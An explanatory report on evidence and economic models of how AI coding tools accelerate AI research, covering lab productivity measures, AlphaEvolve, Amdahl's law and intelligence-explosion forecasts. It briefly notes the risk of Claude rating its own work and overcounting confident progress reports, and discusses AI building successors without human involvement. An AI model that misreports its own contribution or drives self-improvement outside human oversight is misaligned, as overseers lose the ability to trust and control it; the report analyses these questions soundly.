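### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a larger study that followed software through more of the steps between writing it and releasing it to users. It used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next.

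They distinguished three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a finished proposal. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Stage | What it counts | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text written | 17.3 times |
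| Commits | Saved sets of related changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Changes ready for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects | Separate codebases worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | Versions packaged for users | 1.3 times |

The largest drop comes at the start, between lines of code and commits. AI tools may write longer programs for the same purpose, or developers may throw much of the code away. The drop from pull requests to releases is smaller but more informative, because a developer who submits a pull request considers the change finished. Someone must then review it, make sure that it works with other changes and decide that a new version is worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to these human stages.

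The number of releases may understate the gain, since a team can put more improvements into each version without releasing more often. To see whether users were getting more, Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Either the additional apps were poor or people had no time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves and improvements to existing apps.

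Because Demirer and colleagues matched developers across years, anything else that changed on GitHub between the two years could look like an effect of AI. They checked for this by applying the same method to programming tools that don't use AI. They also found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches. This is some evidence that better models increase coding activity, which He and colleagues could not establish at their single firm.

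An AI laboratory is closer to a software firm than to an app developer. A faster training method can be useful to the laboratory without attracting millions of users, so the weak demand for new apps has no direct counterpart in its research. But the laboratory still has to review and integrate the code and decide which changes go into the next model. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck there too, and that its employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

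Anthropic also uses AI to help review code changes. After running an automated Claude reviewer on past changes, it estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website claude.ai. This is impressive because skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through.

### What "written by AI" counts

The figure that laboratories quote most often is the share of code that AI writes, which depends heavily on how it is counted. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30 percent. Both figures predate the agents that spread through the industry later in 2025, so they are a poor guide to how much of Google's code AI writes today.

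Google's researchers explained in 2024 that they measured autocomplete's contribution by dividing the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and typed characters, excluding pasted text. If an engineer accepts 400 characters, types 600 and pastes 1,000 from an older file, AI's share by this measure is 40 percent, although the accepted suggestions make up only 20 percent of the finished text.

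Anthropic instead counts lines of code. In May 2026, it could attribute more than 80 percent of the lines merged into its production code to Claude. The company considers this figure conservative, partly because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and partly because other software generates some of the remaining lines automatically. If such software generated 10 of every 100 lines and Claude wrote 81, Claude would have written 90 percent of the lines written by a person or an AI system.

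By the end of He and colleagues' study, the customer-support firm labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written, yet the best estimate was that AI had multiplied the number of pull requests by only about 1.5. A firm can have AI write nearly all of its code and still be limited by how fast its employees decide what they want and check the results.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which measures research automation more directly than lines of code do. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI to rate how much of each kind of AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the main levels. At AL0 AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction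 while a person supervises. At AL5 no person is involved.

Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3, the level of collaborating, or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly two thirds of it. None of the work reached AL5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes as finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution without human involvement.

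Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. This lets it rate a large amount of work, but it also means that Claude is grading its own contribution. A model might mistake a confident progress report for a finished task, or overlook a conversation in which a colleague supplied the crucial idea. Anthropic could check for such errors by having outside researchers rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company thinks other laboratories could produce the same index with outside validation.

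Even with accurate ratings, it would be hard to tell how much AI speeds up work. As with lines of code, AI's share can rise because people add work they would otherwise have skipped. A laboratory where AI leads one task in 100 could raise that share to 26 percent just by giving AI 34 additional clean-up jobs.

Anthropic gives an example of such additional work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the company gained a more reliable system but did not save four years of an engineer's time.

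The change since February is still too large to dismiss. If Anthropic used the same method throughout, its records must have changed a great deal in six months, and the most natural explanation is that employees began giving AI whole tasks instead of parts of them. Raj also reports that around 30,000 agents were running on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August.

### Who chooses the next step

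A task that Claude leads still starts with a person's instruction. Anthropic has tried to measure how well Claude would make the choices that people make along the way. It picked out 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem such as a training run that kept crashing, had made a wrong choice. It then showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

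Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance alone could shift each figure by 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

The test favours the models because it uses only moments when the researcher went wrong. Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. If researchers took a wrong turn at one decision in ten, a model with these success rates would improve on their choice about 24 percent of the time (0.1 × 64 + 0.9 × 20). Such a model would be useful as an adviser, but a laboratory would probably do worse if it let the model make every decision.

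These are also small decisions within an investigation that someone had already chosen. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. It argues that these gaps may matter less than they seem to, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, but it does not give a figure for how much progress comes this way.

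### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI bases its claim to have built an automated research intern on several measurements of its own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Unlike the target OpenAI announced in 2025, this definition doesn't require research to go faster, so it is easier to meet.

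The clearest finding is that OpenAI's researchers now use agents heavily. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $12,600 over 21 working days. That is around 15 times what developers at He and colleagues' firm spent in April, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. In May, they still ran for fewer hours than people worked.

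An agent's running time isn't comparable to a person's working time. In an hour, an agent may do what would take a researcher ten minutes or a whole day. Three agents may also attempt the same task so that a person can pick the best result.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to sort the tasks researchers had given the agents by how long a person would need, and to judge whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. If agents succeeded at a hypothetical 70 percent of the tasks in that group, they would have completed fewer than 35 percent without help.

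The technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's chart of research tasks as flat. His reading may be compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's "generally" covers several groups of tasks, and some may have improved while others did not. The line can also stay flat while the agents improve, if researchers give them harder tasks as they come to trust them. The classifier adds uncertainty because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, the published success rates are too high.

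The agent's need for help doesn't contradict the claim, because an intern also works under direction, but it does limit the time saved. A researcher who can hand over a task and come back the next day gains most of a day, but gains much less if they have to check every hour whether the agent has gone wrong. OpenAI hasn't published how long the interventions took, which would be more informative than how often they happened.

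Some of the better evidence comes from measures that nobody was trying to maximise. At OpenAI, posts have declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask colleagues for technical help, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw fewer visitors, and one stopped holding them. These declines suggest that agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting that holds up research, a skill that contests don't test directly.

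OpenAI also sorted the text that agents produced by type of work, using another classification from Epoch AI. Research code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs have also grown noticeably, but high-level planning is still a tiny share. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. However, the amount of text may understate agents' part in planning, because a decision that redirects a whole project may take one paragraph, while the code to carry it out may take thousands of lines.

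Researchers also ran more experiments each, with a record number in August. OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had also grown considerably, so it can't credit the agents with all of the increase. Events in August suggest that computing power remains scarce. After OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model for security reasons, the chips allocated to that class of model in one kind of training fell by 59 percent within a week. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. When computing power is this scarce, an agent that writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may mostly increase the number of experiments waiting to run.

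### AlphaEvolve and faster training

The clearest case of AI improving the training of AI is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 and which works much like an entrant in a heuristic contest. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change and supplies a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve sends some of the best versions so far to Google's Gemini models, which propose changes. It then runs and scores each new version, stores the good ones and repeats. Because the method needs no human judgement between rounds, it can test a very large number of ideas, including strange ones.

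Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to code that multiplies large tables of numbers during the training of Gemini itself. The chips can't process such tables all at once, so the code cuts them into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the table. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the blocks, which made the code 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Google DeepMind said that optimising code like this had taken engineers weeks and now took days.

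Code that runs 23 percent faster takes 19 percent less time. If that reduced total training time by 1 percent, the code had accounted for only about 5 percent of the total, so even an instantaneous version could not have saved more than that. A 1 percent saving is still worth $1 million on a training run that costs $100 million, and later runs benefit as well.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide. In both cases, the score measured almost exactly what the company cared about. Google only had to check that the new code gave correct results before using it.

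Success on a graded task carries over less reliably when the task is a small-scale version of the real one. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on training a strong AI model with only a weaker one as supervisor. A score of 0 percent meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the result has been of less immediate use than Google's 1 percent improvement.

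Contest skill plausibly contributes to results like AlphaEvolve's, since the system depends on models that can write correct and efficient code. This supports the idea that better programming speeds up AI research, but only for the parts of research where someone has already defined a way to score the results.

### The pace of a whole laboratory

Anthropic has published several measures of AI's effect at the company. The effect is smaller on measures closer to research progress.

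| Measure at Anthropic | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level |
| Output as staff estimate it, compared with no AI | March 2026 | 4 times (median) |
| Pace of research as a whole, compared with no AI | August 2026 | Significantly faster, but less than double |

Anthropic calls the first figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. The second comes from a poll of 130 employees on research teams, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. If these employees overestimated their speed by as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the real factor would be about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect exactly the same error, but the trial shows how far off an honest estimate can be.

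The third figure is the company's own judgement in its August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on testing and safety that accompanied the model in September, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. "Sustained" matters because a team may speed up for a month after finding an easy improvement, and attribution matters because a company that buys more chips and hires more researchers will make faster progress even without help from AI.

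An employee can produce four times as much while the company moves less than twice as fast. The employee's estimate covers only their own projects, but the company's pace also depends on how long training runs take, how many chips are free and how quickly people agree on what to do next. AI has so far helped much less with these.

The judgement that the pace has less than doubled is more credible than the larger figures in one respect, because it is less flattering to the company's products. But a laboratory also has a reason to keep such an estimate low, since faster automated research would call for stricter safety measures. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, because the sample was small,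 the wording of the questions was a problem, and it is difficult to get accurate answers about productivity. It also objected that the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much faster its research has become. It says its measurements fit a widespread impression among staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" their work, but it warns that overall progress probably won't increase as much as the individual figures.

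No one can yet compare the two companies, because Anthropic rates how independently AI does each kind of work, while OpenAI counts how much text agents produce for each kind. Their definitions of research staff may differ too, since OpenAI includes managers and people who build infrastructure. No outside organisation publishes its own series of measurements, although Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its key figures, and OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress towards self-improving AI. If both companies published Anthropic's automation levels for each of OpenAI's types of work, outsiders could see whether AI was beginning to take over the choice of research questions or only the coding.

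## Models of how automated coding would speed up AI research

Faster coding speeds up AI research only to the extent that coding was limiting it. Economists and forecasters have built models to estimate this extent. They disagree more about the other things research needs than about how well AI writes code.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. The same reasoning applies to a research project. Suppose a project takes one year, and coding accounts for a fraction f of it. If AI makes coding s times as fast, the coding takes f/s years and everything else still takes 1 − f. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of:

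1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If coding is half the work and becomes ten times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If coding takes no time, the factor is 2.

| Share of the work that is coding | Coding ten times as fast | Coding instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

When coding is half the work, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.8, which is most of the possible gain. Coding then takes up only 9 percent of the remaining time, so another tenfold improvement raises the overall factor only to 1.98. The difference between a very good AI programmer and the best programmer in the world may therefore matter little to a laboratory whose researchers already spend most of their time on other things.

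The formula assumes that the other work stays the same, but people work differently when code takes little time to write. A team that used to spend weeks deciding which of five ideas to test could instead build rough versions of all five. If that halved the time spent on everything except coding, the factor would be 1 / (0.25 + 0.05), or 3.3, which is above the maximum of 2 that applies when the other work stays the same. Checking the AI's code would lower the factor from 1.8 to 1.4 if it took an extra 15 percent of the original project time and the rest of the work stayed the same.

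According to the newsletter issue *6/4*, Anthropic argues that even if AI automates most but not all of AI research and engineering, people can become much more productive by concentrating on what remains. Amdahl's law already accounts for this gain, which is large only when little work remains. People who can hand over 90 percent of their work can increase their output tenfold, while those who can hand over half can only double it.

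### Computing power as a second input

Amdahl's law deals only with time, but research also uses chips, and a laboratory can't write its way out of a shortage of them. Economists often describe two inputs with this formula:

R = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

R is research output, L is research labour (by people or AI), and K is the computing power available for experiments. All three start at 1. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. The exponent r describes how easily one input can replace the other. If r is 1, extra labour can make up for missing computing power at a constant rate. As r approaches 0, extra labour always helps, but by less and less. If r is negative, the scarcer input sets an upper limit on output.

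With a = 0.5, K fixed at 1 and r = −1, the formula becomes 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5), which is Amdahl's law for a project that is half coding. With unlimited labour, 0.5/L falls to zero and output reaches 1 / 0.5, so output can at most double. With r = −0.25, the limit is 0.5^(−4), or 16 times the original output.

| Research labour | Output if r = −1 | Output if r = −0.25 | Output if r is close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
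| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited |

The top row helps explain why past experience does little to show which model is right. If a laboratory doubled its research staff without buying chips, one model predicts an output of 1.33 and another predicts 1.41, and the laboratory could hardly tell the difference. Yet progress can never more than double in the first model, while the second has no limit.

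The weight a is easier to estimate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if a company spends efficiently, a 1 percent increase in an input raises output by about 1 percent times that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. On that basis, 10 percent more labour would raise research output by about 3 percent.

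Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, earlier tried to estimate how well labour and computing power substitute for each other, using changes in their relative prices. If researchers become more expensive and laboratories respond by buying many more chips per researcher, the two are easy to substitute. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Estimates of how much labour contributes to faster AI research seem to depend on how one counts computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power used for training has historically grown four- to fivefold. Laboratories can run far more useful experiments each year if small experiments reveal what works in large models, but slightly fewer if an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training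 run. An economist who saw research speed up would draw opposite conclusions about labour's contribution depending on whether the number of experiments had shrunk or grown rapidly.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude that if experiments do have to grow in proportion, the limited data rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve these extrapolations. AI labour might therefore reduce the need for chips. One of METR's RE-Bench tasks tests the ability to extrapolate from small models.

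### The case for a rapid acceleration

Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They note that leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and argue that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, a single company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on its present chips, if each system takes about as much computing power to run as today's do.

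These AI researchers would then improve the software, including the methods for training and running models. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Forethought, a research organisation, made a similar argument in 2025 and stressed that software improvements don't have to wait for new chip factories.

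Each discovery may make the next one harder, so a larger workforce does not guarantee that progress will accelerate. Chan and colleagues compare these two effects using the return to research effort. A return of 1.2 means that each doubling of effort eventually brings 1.2 doublings of software efficiency. After full automation, efficiency determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, so progress speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

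The paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return in three areas of AI research, and calculates that at those levels the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that the return stays constant and that nothing else slows progress, but the paper lists several possible obstacles: chips and training data could run short, some tasks could be hard to automate, and the largest training runs can take three months or more.

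The timing is just as uncertain. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete AI research projects that take people months. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave a more than 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project expects an automated coder to take over a laboratory's programming first, and an automated researcher to take over the rest of AI research later. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the project's scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI first automates its own research. Within months, it creates training material for its successors and develops a way to learn as efficiently as a person does.

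The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts give some of the earliest dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of an AI system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and says he differs from the project on this. That suggests the project's median is no later than the end of 2027.

The second stage depends on research taste. The AI Futures Project assumes that taste, like coding, improves as developers train more capable models. This assumption is important because better taste can compensate for a shortage of chips. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, and better choices of experiments raise that to one in five, the same chips produce four times as many improvements. In the two-input formula, better taste has the same effect as a larger K, so it also raises the ceiling on output.

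The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to think AI could manage with less research taste than people have. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he compares AI research to the kind of mathematics AI is best at, where great persistence turns up many results that were fairly easy to reach. He points out that models failed to add four-digit numbers in 2023 and have since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The comparison is weaker where each attempt is an expensive training run.

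### Why sceptics expect less

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that returns diminish at every step, so each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the last, while the cost in chips and money keeps rising. He argues that even fully autonomous AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

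In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam also questions what the millions of AI researchers would accomplish. He reviews experiments with many agents working in parallel and finds that they solve a large number of problems faster but soon stop getting better at hard ones. A million copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. If he is right, L in the formula should grow much more slowly than the number of agents. He grants that there is little experimental data and that a better way of dividing up problems could change this conclusion.

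Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view by looking at spending. Noahpinion reports their finding that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This does not directly contradict the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, because the return to research effort can stay above 1 as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

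AI may also be using up the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent optimising an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches picks very quickly at first, then contributes nothing until someone builds a taller robot, so its early speed is a poor guide to how many apples it will eventually pick.

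Cunningham and colleagues show how such a spurt can end even if AI remains excellent at its part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half of the computation used to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no further improvement to it can more than double overall efficiency. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computation instead of researchers' time. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. Contest skill seems more relevant to the first kind of work.

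They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Progress could speed up in the narrow capabilities alone. Laboratories would then report rapid progress on tasks that a program can grade, including contests and parts of mathematics, while models improved at their usual pace in messier work. Broad capabilities could still benefit, for instance if a narrow system found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

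The time AI research takes may be harder to reduce than the labour. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines how long the feedback loop takes to get from one generation of AI to the next, and shows that capabilities can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless that time rapidly approaches zero. If every generation needs a three-month training run, there can be only four generations a year, however clever the researchers are. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Three months is also not a firm minimum, because developers can improve an existing model through further training without starting again.

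### What people in the field say

Researchers who see the work up close also disagree. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that some see today's AI tools as the start of a self-improvement loop, while others find them no more remarkable than the move from machine code to modern programming languages. CSET concluded that the evidence was insufficient to forecast how far automation would go.

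Some employees of AI companies are much more certain. IFP, an American think tank, describes an open letter in which they called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP reads the letter as claiming that leading companies are close to fully automating AI research. It found support for rapid progress toward full automation, but much less understanding of how much acceleration would follow. The signatories are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues, though they have seen systems that outsiders haven't.

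Predictions collected before most of the recent progress were more cautious. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would show which input managers feel short of, but they could not reveal the ceiling on output, because doubling labour has almost the same effect under very different values of r. Asking about a hundredfold increase would distinguish the models better, though no manager has experienced one.

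### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues turn the argument into a test that a laboratory could apply to itself. They ask how much a slightly better model must help research for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, and they measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

Cunningham and colleagues first estimate the return to research effort. They set it at 1 because software efficiency and total research effort each roughly tripled every year around 2024. They then estimate how much more efficient software must become to produce a better model. In Epoch AI's data, the index rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.72. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, so raising the index by one point requires software to be roughly 15 percent more efficient.

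With a return of 1, effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to maintain the pace. So if a model that is one point better raises research effort by more than 15 percent, each improvement speeds up the next. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research more than 15 percent more productive.

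The available evidence points to a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

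Feedback below the threshold still speeds up research. If feedback is at 9 percent and the threshold is 15 percent, an initial gain leads to a second gain about 0.6 times as large, a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold as a reproduction number of 1, like that of an epidemic, which grows only if each case causes more than one new case. It adds that AI could cross the threshold before any acceleration was visible, and that progress could be rapid without crossing it.

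The 9 percent figure could easily be too high, because it depends on a fourfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be 4.4 percent per point, and the feedback would have to be about 3.5 times stronger.

The estimate could also be too low for the latest models, because it averages over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought the whole fourfold increase, the recent return would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold.

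The threshold depends on how fast software efficiency is improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list widely varying estimates of that rate. The table changes only the rate and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research effort | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
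| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Nine percent per point would already be enough at the highest estimate. But research effort may be growing faster than in 2024, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding what laboratories should measure than for judging whether an acceleration has begun. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

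### METR's report from inside Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a study based on extensive access to Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional blog post by an OpenAI employee, quotes the study's main finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A few days before the study was published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

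According to Noahpinion, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the earlier pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI has made research about 1.7 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's judgement in August that the effect was significant but less than a doubling.

A factor of 1.7 spread over the 16 index points in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would be just over 3 percent per point. By that rough measure, the feedback would have to be nearly five times stronger to sustain itself, close to the lower end of Naam's range. So METR's finding can be right even if no intelligence explosion has started. But it counts against one of Naam's arguments from September, that there was no sign yet of any acceleration.

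Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR used Anthropic's internal capability index and Anthropic removed a good deal of the data from the public version. Hyperdimensional reports that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were among the sceptics, who objected that the public report lacked rigour and that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

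METR had anticipated part of the second objection, since it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. But if the supply of chips for experiments and for running agents grew unusually fast, those chips may explain some of the progress credited to AI. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, where a narrow acceleration would appear first.

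### Evidence that could separate the views

The models disagree about a handful of quantities, most of which only the laboratories can measure.

| Quantity | Fast view | Sceptical view | Useful observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research gained from a slightly better model | Near the threshold and rising | A fifth to a tenth of what is needed | Output of similar teams given older and newer models at random |
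| Return to research effort | 1.2 to 1.9 | Probably falling as ideas get harder | Yearly software efficiency and research spending since 2024 |
| Computing power per experiment | Small experiments are enough | Experiments must grow with the largest models | Whether ideas that win in small models also win in large ones |
| Research taste | Improves with training, as coding did | Stays scarce | Results of experiments chosen by AI and by people |
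| Time per generation | Shrinks as models improve | Long training runs set a minimum | Intervals between models of clearly higher capability |

The most direct test of the two-input model would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive but suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. This would also allow much larger changes, since a laboratory can run a hundred times as many agents on one project but can't hire a hundred times as many people. Under the formula with a = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in agents on the same chips would raise output 2-fold if r is −1, about 5-fold if it is −0.25, and 10-fold if it is near 0. A careful experiment could distinguish between these values of r, though a small increase in output might also mean that the agents were duplicating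 one another's work, as Naam expects.

Measuring research taste needs a separate experiment. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas gave agents no advantage, but they tested only problems that came with a score and had half-hour trials. A laboratory could ask its senior researchers and its best model for separate lists of proposed experiments, run a random sample from each list with equal computing power, and count how many led to changes kept in the next large model. If the model's proposals did as well as the researchers', a shortage of human taste would no longer be a good reason to expect slow progress. If they did much worse, faster coding would mainly help the laboratory test its own researchers' ideas.
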